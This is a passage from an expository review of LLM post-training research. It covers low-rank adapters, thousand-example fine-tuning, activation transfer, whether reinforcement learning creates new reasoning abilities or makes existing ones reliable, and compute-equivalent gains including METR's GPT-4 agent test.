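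It is less clear how far such results extend beyond Qwen. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained adapters with GRPO on very hard mathematics problems. A rank-1 adapter reached 79.3% on the base version of Qwen3 8B. With the same general recipe, the best LoRA adapter reached only 2.7% on Llama 3.1 8B and 2.3% on Apertus 8B. They suggest that the amount of pre-training matters, since Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion tokens and the others on about 15 trillion, but acknowledge that the models also differ in architecture and data. A simpler possible explanation is that Llama and Apertus rarely solved such hard problems, so GRPO would have had almost nothing to reinforce.

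Kazakov and Javat also found that a larger adapter can be worse. On Qwen3, accuracy slipped to 73.1% at rank 64 and collapsed to 4.7% at rank 128. A rank-128 adapter can represent every change that a rank-1 adapter can, so the training failed for some reason other than a lack of capacity. Thinking Machines Lab saw no such collapse, and Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to details such as batch size and the learning-rate schedule. In Kazakov and Javat's tests, two adapter designs with more built-in structure stayed stable and were competitive with full fine-tuning.

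Adapters and full fine-tuning can produce different models even when their scores are similar. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the weight matrices the two methods produce and found very different structures.

### A thousand examples

All of these methods limit how many numbers training adjusts, while a separate line of work limits the number of training examples. LIMA (2023), an early case, used 1,000 examples to fine-tune a model to answer users' requests well. It proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model acquires its core abilities in pre-training and needs only a little fine-tuning to show them in the form users want.

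Two 2025 projects, s1 and LIMO, made a similar case for mathematical reasoning. LIMO used fewer than a thousand examples. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral dissertation by one of the s1 researchers, describes how s1 worked. The team selected 1,000 questions for quality, difficulty and variety from a pool of 59,000 and paired them with worked reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples for 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

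The model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on the 2024 AIME, from 84.0% to 92.6% on a set of 500 competition problems, and from 49.0% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The AIME gain is weaker evidence than it looks because it amounts to seven more problems solved out of 30, but all three scores rose. Training on the full 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain.

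About half the answers in the dataset were wrong. Yang infers that the model was learning patterns of reasoning rather than correct answers, and that the ability to reason must already have been in its weights. He also argues that no amount of post-training can bring out an ability the model didn't gain in pre-training. The s1 results don't establish that, because they show one model improving quickly, and its maker had already post-trained it, including with instruction tuning.

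Critics of such results usually object that strong base models have already seen a great deal of similar material. Yang accepts that they have, and relies on it when he points to the proofs, code and scientific arguments in pre-training data. The objection matters when people read s1 as a general statement about how little training it takes to teach reasoning. A thousand examples were enough for a model pre-trained on trillions of tokens, but a model pre-trained on less mathematics might need far more. The thousand examples also didn't bring out everything that fine-tuning could, since a model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.6% on the same AIME.

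### Moving an ability without training

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to give a model the benefits of post-training without training it. Their "Master Key" hypothesis is that an ability corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process text, and that a simple mapping can transfer this direction to another model.

To move mathematical reasoning from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 14-billion-parameter one, researchers ran the same questions through the small model's base and post-trained versions. At each layer, they combined the differences between the two sets of activations into a single direction. They also ran questions through both base models and fitted a linear map from the small model's activations to the large one's. They then passed the direction through this map and added it to the large base model's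 activations at every layer while it wrote its answers. No weights changed, so this is not even soft training, though the researchers tuned settings, such as how strongly to add the direction, on a separate set of questions.

The large base model's score on AGIEval Math, a collection of exam questions, rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the 67.8% scored by its maker's post-trained version. That version is a weak comparison, however, because the small post-trained model scored 75.6% on the same test. The reverse transfer, from the large Qwen3 model to the small one, raised the AGIEval score from 52.3% to 58.9% with one way of estimating the direction and lowered it to 49.5% with another. For an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model, the score rose from 50.7% to 54.0% at best, compared with 70.6% after ordinary post-training.

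The team also extracted a direction for step-by-step reasoning by comparing one model's activations with and without an instruction to reason that way. Transferring this direction had roughly the same effect as typing the instruction. It raised Gemma 2 9B's score on GSM8K from 3.0% to 60.1%, compared with 66.6% for the instruction alone. The smaller Gemma 2 2B rose from 5.8% to only 9.5% with the transfer and 13.3% with the instruction.

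Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the method can activate a dormant ability but cannot introduce an absent one. There is good support for the claim that it can activate dormant abilities. The claim that it cannot introduce absent ones is harder to test, because the main sign of absence is that prompts and transferred directions failed to bring the ability out, and other methods might have succeeded.

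### How much a small change can carry

OpenAI argued that its light tuning of GPT-3 could teach the model little that was new, and this argument is stronger for smaller interventions. Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, just enough to store the alphabet once. Those numbers cannot contain a method for solving arithmetic problems, so the method must already have been in the frozen model.

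A soft prompt can hold much more. At the same precision, 20 vectors of width 4,096 take up about 164 kilobytes, which could in principle store the answers to about 650,000 four-option questions. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite proofs that soft prompts can make a transformer, the type of network behind language models, memorise a finite dataset perfectly. They prove that typed prompts of manageable length cannot do this. Real training may never find such a soft prompt, but a good score on the training questions is still no evidence that the model already knew the answers. Testing for that requires new questions, and preferably new answers too, as in Qin and Eisner's stricter test.

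Small datasets can also carry information. If each of the thousand s1 solutions ran to 4,000 tokens, the model would have trained on four million tokens of a stronger model's reasoning. That is a tiny amount compared with pre-training, but it is plenty to teach a habit such as checking one's work.

Facts seem to be harder to teach this way. In another experiment, Yang tried to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. Without seeing the texts, the model answered 39.5% of multiple-choice questions about them correctly. Further pre-training on the texts themselves lowered its score. Yang then had GPT-4 write 455 million tokens of commentary on how the people, things and ideas in each text relate to one another. Training on this commentary raised the score to 56.2%, and commentary from a much weaker model also produced steady gains. The source material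 was the same throughout, so the size of a dataset is a poor guide to how much a model will learn from it.

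## Does post-training create abilities or make existing ones reliable?

Reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% with no demonstrations to copy. Some researchers think this kind of training teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Others think the base model could already solve most of those problems occasionally, and that training makes it solve them reliably. If the second group is right, pre-training limits what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can achieve, and anyone with enough computing power can estimate that limit beforehand by sampling the base model many times.

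The usual test compares the base and trained models on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, at large values of k, often 128, 256 or 1,024. If the base model catches up as k grows, the trained model's advantage was mostly reliability. If the trained model stays ahead even at the largest k, it can probably solve problems that the base model can't solve in that many attempts.

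### How the curves cross

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt on 80% of the problems in a test and no chance on the rest. After training, it has a 90% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest. With these invented numbers, the expected scores are

base model: 0.8 × (1 − 0.95^k)

trained model: 0.6 × (1 − 0.1^k)

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
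| 1 | 4% | 54% |
| 4 | 15% | 60% |
| 16 | 45% | 60% |
| 28 | 61% | 60% |
| 64 | 77% | 60% |
| 256 | 80% | 60% |

Someone who asks once would much prefer the trained model, but the base model would serve them better if they could make 28 or more attempts and check the answers.

Training can cause these losses because it maximises the average reward. When the model rarely solves a problem, training often has no correct answer to reinforce, while updates for other problems keep changing the shared weights. But a crossing does not prove that the model can no longer solve the lost problems. If the trained model in the example kept a 0.1% chance of solving each lost problem, it would still score only about 65% at 256 attempts, and the graph would look much the same.

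### The case that base models could already do it

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the comparison at the centre of the dispute in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B with versions that other groups had trained using RLVR. They also tested models trained to write code and to solve mathematics problems that include images, though the starting models for these had already had some post-training. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without solved examples to imitate, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

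The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and usually passed them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME at least once, while the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

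Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the one-attempt gain came in the first 150 steps, which barely reduced coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts. The next 300 steps raised the one-attempt score by 3.2 points but lowered the 256-attempt score by 4.4. On MATH500, an easier set of 500 problems, coverage after 150 steps was a point above the base model's, so training doesn't always narrow what a model can solve. All six reinforcement learning algorithms tested left the one-attempt score more than 40 points below the base model's 256-attempt score, so there was still a lot of room to improve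 reliability before any ceiling set by the base model could matter.

Two smaller studies also suggest that post-training makes existing abilities more reliable rather than creating new ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised its one-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop would be a single problem on a 30-problem test, so it is weak evidence that the model lost any abilities, but there was no sign of a gain. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before training, when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after training. When its tokens were sampled randomly instead, the untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

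Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The distilled model stayed clearly ahead at every number of attempts, as expected when a stronger model supplies the solutions. But DeepSeek-R1 had developed much of its skill through reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows that the distilled model gained something new but doesn't settle whether DeepSeek-R1 did too.

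### Lucky guesses and unfinished answers

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k even on the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A set of 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Qu therefore treats pass@k as just one working measure of what a base model can solve. Lucky guesses also help the model that gives more varied answers, which is usually the base model.

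Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after removing problems that looked easy to guess, they found sound solutions for five of six problems with the base model and four of six with the trained one. The AIME sample is tiny, but the results for code also count against lucky guessing, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. Lucky guesses probably inflate some of the base models' scores without explaining the whole pattern.

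Training can raise a model's test score without improving its reasoning, because every test limits how long an answer can be and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Shan Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) separates the effect of finishing more answers from that of better reasoning. Suppose a model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 70% of those right, for a score of 42%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 72% of those right, for a score of 64.8%. Of the 22.8-point gain, 21.6 points come from finishing more answers and 1.2 from getting a larger share of the finished answers right.

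Yang applied this method to 20 published models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All were trained from models that already wrote long reasoning, a case that Yue and colleagues had mostly left open. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from whether models finished their answers within the limit. On problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the starting models' score rose from 44% to 80% when they had 64,000 tokens, compared with 68% for the trained models. The starting models had needed more tokens to answer, and much of the apparent improvement in reasoning came from the trained models reasoning more briefly.

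For 16 of the 20 models, the starting model already finished nearly all its answers within the training limit. Almost all of these 16 models' gain on physics came from being right more often. Yang also measured how much the trained models scored on problems that their starting models had finished and got wrong eight times out of eight, then subtracted what the starting models scored on problems that the trained models had finished and got wrong every time. This net gain was at most 2.1 points on each of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, about five held up when Yang took new samples or read the solutions.

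A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem would fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time. Using so few attempts should therefore make it easier for a trained model to look as if it had learned something new, yet there was little sign of this. The main physics set also left out problems that another model had never solved, which limits how many new successes could appear, but Yang checked the result on 671 problems without this filter.

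### Whether longer training helps

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025) is the best-known attempt to show that it can. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, describes ProRL's results as mixed. The range of problems the model could solve kept growing on some difficult coding tasks and on some tasks unlike those in its training data, but levelled off on others.

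Yang's comparison includes a later model, ProRL v2. At the length limit used in its training, its entire gain on physics came from finishing more answers. This is little evidence about coding, where the original work found some of its clearest growth, but it means that a higher score after long training could come simply from finishing more answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that a short run mainly taught its model the expected format, and that longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

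The crossing that Yue and colleagues found seems to be common but not inevitable, and training length seems to be only one factor. The survey suggests that conflicting results often reflect how well the base model already suited the task. A model trained on millions of mathematics solutions may learn little new from a few hundred more steps of training on mathematics, but it has more room to improve on an unfamiliar task.

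### Combining simple skills

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* with puzzles whose rules they had deliberately made unfamiliar. In one, a model combines two three-letter sequences by adding the alphabet positions of their corresponding letters, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The other puzzles involve coded movements along a line, knitting instructions and the turns of a Rubik's cube.

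In one study, researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO for 100 steps, using only single-operation problems, then tested them on 800 problems that each chained together two to five operations. Of the problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained model solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, and its average success rate on those was about 60%. Across the whole test, the trained models stayed ahead of the starting models as the number of attempts grew, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found.

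A model can start solving problems it had always failed without learning any new step, because the success rates of the steps multiply. Raising the rate for each of five steps from 30% to 70% raises the rate for the whole chain from about 0.24% (0.3^5) to about 17% (0.7^5). Wang and colleagues found that the product of the success rates for individual steps predicted success on whole problems, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

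Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many failures it takes to call a problem unsolvable. A model with a 0.24% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail 128 times in a row about 73% of the time, but it would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts about 91% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that 128 failures only rule out success rates above roughly 2.3%. The test also required an exact match in an unfamiliar notation, so some of the early failures may have been errors in writing the answer. Still, the experiment shows that practice on easy problems can make much harder ones practical to solve, which the theory that training only reweights whole solutions doesn't account for.

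The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered, though Qwen declined much less.

### Adding a little help from a teacher

Cai and colleagues, whose curriculum combined GRPO with about 20 teacher-written solutions per round, report an even larger expansion. Across their five models, they counted 538 cases in which a starting model failed a problem in all 256 attempts. After training, the models solved 226 of these but could no longer solve 38 that they had solved before, so the number of unsolved cases fell to 350.

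These totals need some caution. Cai and colleagues count 86 problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially left unsolved, but the percentages they report imply about 53. Some of their starting scores are also surprisingly low. Qwen2.5-7B got 17.7% on MATH500 with one attempt, compared with 34.5% in Yue and colleagues' tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 24.0%, whereas Yue and colleagues reached 74.4% with the same algorithm. Prompts, length limits and training data may explain the differences. But a weak comparison run makes the curriculum look better, and some of its gain may come from answers that the starting models failed to finish or format.

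The result is good evidence that post-training as a whole can create abilities, but weaker evidence that rewards alone can, because a teacher supplied some of the solutions.

Help of this kind doesn't always carry over to new problems. Yang tried five ways of giving an 8-billion-parameter model what it was missing on physics problems it almost never solved, namely which quantities and principles to consider, during reinforcement learning. The help changed the model's behaviour in training, but Yang could not show that it improved results on new problems more than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The experiment was small, so it doesn't rule out a benefit at a larger scale.

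### What training changes inside an answer

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) went beyond counting solved problems and tried to find which changes to a base model's answers would reproduce the effect of training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on competition mathematics, without supervised fine-tuning, and tested both versions on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They had removed any 2022 and 2023 AIME problems from the training data. With 16 attempts per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens, training raised the average success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%.

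The trained model nearly always began its answers with "Alright, I have this problem" and wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. The researchers wanted to know whether these differences mattered.

The researchers first tried power sampling, which makes a model's most probable responses even more likely to be chosen. The method draws each response in proportion to its probability raised to a power, in this case 4, so a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 2^4, or 16, times as probable. No program could list every possible response, so the method approximates this sampling by repeatedly rewriting part of a response and using the probabilities to decide whether to keep the change.

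On MATH500, power sampling raised the base model's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, about 18% of the gain from training. On the AIME, it did not consistently beat ordinary sampling and did no better than always choosing the most likely token. It also nearly doubled the share of AIME answers that never reached a final result, from 12.2% to 22.4%. Reinforcement learning may still have only reweighted what the base model could already write. It rewards correct responses, whereas power sampling favours probable ones, and the most probable answer to a hard problem may well be wrong.

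The researchers then ran the base and trained models side by side. Where both ranked the same next token highest, the base model sampled a token as usual. Where they disagreed, at about 4% of positions, the program took the trained model's first choice. This raised the success rate to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

| What wrote the answer | Average success per attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
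|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own first choice at the points of disagreement | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice at the points of disagreement | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain with no help from the trained model. It seems to have cued a style of careful reasoning that the base model already had. The later choices mattered more, adding another 5.2 percentage points. Using the base model's own first choice at the same places produced less than a third of that improvement, so the benefit did not come only from reduced randomness.

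The researchers could not imitate those later choices with simple rules either. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points lowered its success rate to 4.5%, perhaps because it interrupted reasoning that was going well. In a sample of successful answers, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and words such as "Alright" and "Wait" were only a small share.

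The result shows that the base model could carry out most of the steps once the trained model had set the direction. But the 4% figure may understate the trained model's influence. The combined answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model chose roughly 250 of them. Each choice changed the text from which the base model continued, so together they could change an answer substantially.

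At 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the combination 67.5%. The combination's lead over the trained model is larger than Zhang and colleagues would expect from chance, but chance might explain its lead over the base model. A random mixture of complete answers from the two models scored only 61.5%, so combining them within each answer seems to have helped. The trained model's choices are evidently useful on some problems that it rarely solves by itself, so its own pass@256 understates what training added. However, the combination has an advantage in this comparison because it runs both models at every step.

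The detailed experiments used one small model and one kind of mathematics. Borrowing tokens worked about as well on MATH500 for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2 3B, recovering 88.6% and 86.5% of the gain. But the researchers tested the effects of "Alright" and "Wait" only on the 4-billion-parameter model. The base model's AIME score also varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% across repeated runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

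### Accessible support

Li and Liu offer a way to fit these results together. They define a model's "accessible support" as the behaviours it can produce within limited budgets for sampling, search and training. Post-training that makes these behaviours more reliable is elicitation, and post-training that adds new ones to the set is creation. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do both, depending on where the successful examples come from.

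One of the four situations they describe is demonstration-covered elicitation, where the model already shows the behaviour often and the training data contains plenty of examples of it. Learning to use the expected answer format usually belongs here, and the effect of "Alright" roughly does too.

Tail reweighting applies when the model produces complete successes, but rarely. Rewarding these successes can make them common. This fits most of what Yue and colleagues found, the 29 school mathematics problems, and the reliability improvements that Yang measured. It can produce large gains on a benchmark without any new ability.

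In barrier-crossing discovery, success depends on several unlikely steps in a row, so even a large sample may contain no complete success to reward. Training can help only if something changes how the model produces its attempts, such as a search program, a tool, rewards for partial progress or a teacher. The curriculum experiment fits this description well, and the puzzle experiment arguably does too, because practising single operations let the models earn rewards for parts of a problem before they could solve the whole.

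In the last case, the unsupported regime, neither the model's attempts nor the demonstrations contain the behaviour, so there is nothing to reward or copy. Li and Liu think that more pre-training, new data or a different kind of model could produce the behaviour. None of the experiments above is a clear example of this regime.

The framework is most helpful in answering the objection that reinforcement learning can clearly create abilities, since programs have used it to discover new strategies in games. Li and Liu agree that it can, but they attribute this to combining rewards with search, interaction or new information, because rewards alone can only select from what the model tries. That seems right, though it is partly a matter of definition, because training also changes what the model tries next.

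Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support has no fixed boundary. A solution with five steps, each of which the model has a 30% chance of getting right, falls outside it with 128 attempts but inside it with several thousand. Part of the dispute is about which sampling budget to use, which more experiments won't settle. Within the usual budgets, the evidence for elicitation is strong for mathematics and single-answer coding problems, especially when a model already knows the subject well. The evidence for creation is good when a teacher supplies solutions, and promising but narrower when a model learns to combine skills it has practised separately.

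The experiments don't show that RLVR can never give a model abilities its base model lacks. Nor is a higher one-attempt score proof of a new ability.

### Larger training runs, tools and long tasks

The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and many had 8 billion or fewer. The training runs were also short. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight answers per problem, which produced about 460,000 answers. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has 671 billion parameters, produced 5.3 million. Longer runs give rare successes more chances to appear. But a larger base model may also be able to solve more problems from the start, in which case more of the gain would come from elicitation. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

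Tools could make a bigger difference because they give a model information it doesn't have. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model has to search for the director's name and then use that name in a second search. If it can search only once per attempt, more attempts won't solve the problem unless it already knows part of the answer. Zhai, Shao and colleagues therefore varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions with a search tool, then gave it 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of searching in each attempt.

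Reinforcement learning on 200 questions raised a model's score from 77 to 81 on a set of 100 questions that needed one search to build on another. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, and its lead over the original model grew with the number of attempts. Supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 questions lowered the score to 73. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can create abilities in agents (models that use tools over several steps).

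Four extra questions are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. On mathematics problems, which the training had left out, the model gained three questions and lost three, so changes of this size can happen by chance. Adding the 100 questions that needed two separate searches makes the evidence somewhat stronger, since the trained model gained ten questions and lost two over both sets. But this is one small model searching among ten paragraphs per question, and Zhai and colleagues' own analysis suggests that training mainly made it favour strategies it already had and use the retrieved information better.

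The distinction between reliability and new ability is less useful for long tasks. On a task of 200 steps, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of completing the task from about 0.0035% to about 13%. The model would have learned no new kind of step, but for its users, the task would have gone from practically impossible to feasible. Real agents can also notice and correct mistakes, a skill that training can improve, so long tasks are more achievable than this calculation suggests.

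The same tasks are also the hardest to test. Making 256 attempts at a mathematics problem takes little compute, and a program can check the answers. For a task that takes an agent a full day, 256 attempts would require 256 days of agent time per problem, with a fresh environment and a dependable check for each attempt.

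## How large are the gains, and what do they cost?

A forecaster also needs to know how much post-training improves a model, whether it adds a new ability or makes an old one dependable. Percentage points are a poor guide because ten points on a mathematics contest may be much harder to gain than ten points on a reading test, and they don't show how the improvement compares with the main alternative, spending more on pre-training.

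### Measuring gains in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the number of times more training compute (arithmetic operations) that would have produced the same improvement as the enhancement. They define it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
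2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a tool raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, and a model without the tool would need five times the training compute to reach 55%, the gain is 5. The definition assumes that developers use compute as efficiently as possible in both cases.

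The third step is the hard one because it usually involves a model that nobody has trained. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than new experiments. They looked for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it.

In one such case, Toolformer, researchers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translation system and a calendar. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the original model took 1.5 × 10^22 operations to train and that GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23, about 20 times as many. Toolformer still beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Since GPT-3 fell short of p* without tools, C′ is more than 20 times C, and the gain on those tasks exceeds 20.

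The fine-tuning used about 0.06% as much compute as the original training, a figure that Davidson and colleagues round to 0.1%. It ran for 2,000 steps, each on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 262 million tokens in all. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning the model's roughly 6 billion parameters took about 9.4 × 10^18 operations.

On a set of question-answering benchmarks, Toolformer beat only OPT-66B, which used about seven times as much training compute, so its gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than sevenfold. It did not improve significantly on translation, even though it could use a translation tool. All these gains come from the training and the tools together. GPT-3 had no calculator or search engine, so the comparison can't show how much it would have improved with the same tools but without Toolformer's fine-tuning.

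### From no gain to several thousand

Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for more than a dozen enhancements. Most were equivalent to using over 5 times the training compute on at least one benchmark, and many to using over 20 times. The table gives a selection, with the one-time cost as a share of the original training compute. The last column shows how much more compute each use of the model takes.

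| Enhancement | What changes | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Computing per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | The prompt | About 2 on two benchmarks, over 26 on a third | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Toolformer | Weights and tools | None on translation, over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 solutions | A second model and more attempts | Over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
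| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations (Orca) | Weights | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | Weights | About 5 on two easier benchmarks, over 67 on two harder ones | 10% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT | Weights | None on many benchmarks, over 130 on three, over 3,900 on following instructions | 0.3% | Unchanged |

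In 2022, OpenAI tuned GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback. When people compared the answers, supervised fine-tuning improved on a well-prompted GPT-3 by more than a 30-fold increase in model size would have. Reinforcement learning improved on the fine-tuned model by more than a 130-fold increase would have, and the two factors multiply to 3,900.

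The figure of 130 is the largest in the table and one of the least informative. It comes from a test of truthfulness and two tests of summarising, on which the tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters beat the original with 175 billion. Davidson and colleagues call the figure overly optimistic, because the raters judged almost exactly what the training had optimised. On many other language benchmarks, the tuning brought no gain. This training was very good value for a company that wanted a model to follow instructions, but it did not improve the model at everything, as even a modest increase in pre-training would have.

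### What the multipliers leave out

Many of the figures are lower bounds because published results seldom include an untuned model of exactly the size needed to match the tuned one. If a small tuned model beats the largest untuned model available, the gain is at least the ratio of their compute, but the results don't show how much larger it is.

Even a claim of "at least" depends on how well the larger model was trained. Google's PaLM 540B, which appears in several of the comparisons, was trained on too little data for its size, so it performed worse than a model trained with that much compute should. An enhancement that let a smaller model match it was therefore worth less than the ratio suggests. Using PaLM, Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step) at a factor of about 9, but they found much smaller gains when they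 repeated the estimate with newer models.

Where Davidson and colleagues give an approximate value instead of a bound, they often got it by assuming that each multiplication of compute adds the same number of points. In one case, a developer improved a model that checks mathematical solutions by training it on human judgments of every step, which raised the score by 8 points. Using 200 times more pre-training compute had raised the score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. The 8 points are then worth

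200^(8/20) ≈ 8 times the compute

The result depends heavily on how much the extra compute helped. If 200 times the compute had added only 5 points, the same 8-point improvement would count as 200^(8/5), or about 4,800. A huge compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean either that the enhancement is very good or that pre-training does little for the task. For Minerva with majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits its most common answer, this method gives a gain of 1.2 million on a hard mathematics benchmark. Davidson and colleagues rightly consider some of these values implausible. The measure fails for tasks that a bare model couldn't do after any amount of pre-training, such as running an experiment with laboratory equipment.

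Gains from different enhancements also can't simply be multiplied. Multiplying the figures for Toolformer, solved examples and the trained checker would give over 13,000, but they come from different tasks, and enhancements that help with the same task often correct the same mistakes. For example, a calculator and a majority vote both correct arithmetic slips, so adding the second leaves it fewer to correct. Contributions can also be uneven. DeepMind added six enhancements one after another to a billion-parameter version of AlphaCode, its programming model, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two of the six accounted for practically all of the gain, while three slightly lowered the score when they were added. Together, the six improved the score about as much as using six times the training compute would have.

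Multiplication also assumes that an enhancement gives the same gain at every model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) drops this assumption and defines the gain as a function f(C) such that the improved method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. A single multiplier is then the value of f at one scale. Chain-of-thought prompting usually helps larger models more, so a value measured on a small model may be too low for a large one, though for other enhancements it may be too high.

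The cost figures also cover only computing, leaving out human labor and the experiments that failed before a method worked. The checker trained on individual steps, for example, needed 800,000 human judgments, which would take over 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

### METR's test of GPT-4

Davidson and colleagues had to compare models that often differed in more than one way. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had rare access to the base version of GPT-4. In an experiment published in March 2024, METR compared the base model with two versions that OpenAI had post-trained from it. It left out GPT-4 Turbo because that model probably had a different base.

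The test had 195 tasks in 12 families. The model worked as an agent, running commands on a computer to repair a faulty server, build a simple website or find the answer to a difficult question. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, at least ten times what an efficient solution would need, and scores had stopped rising by that point. None of the agents had practised on these tasks.

| Agent | Tasks completed |
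|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, simple scaffolding and an example in the prompt | 5% (±2) |
| GPT-4 as released in June 2023, simple scaffolding | 30% (±6) |
| The same model with METR's best scaffolding | 38% (±6) |

OpenAI's post-training accounts for nearly all of the first difference, since the scaffolding was essentially the same. The second difference comes mostly from changes around the model. METR improved the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and had the model propose eight actions at each step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, then chose the best one. Generating and choosing among eight actions roughly doubled the tokens the agent used. The 8-point gain was not statistically significant, so it may be partly or wholly due to chance. METR took the results as tentative evidence that an agent is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has trained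 it competently for this kind of work.

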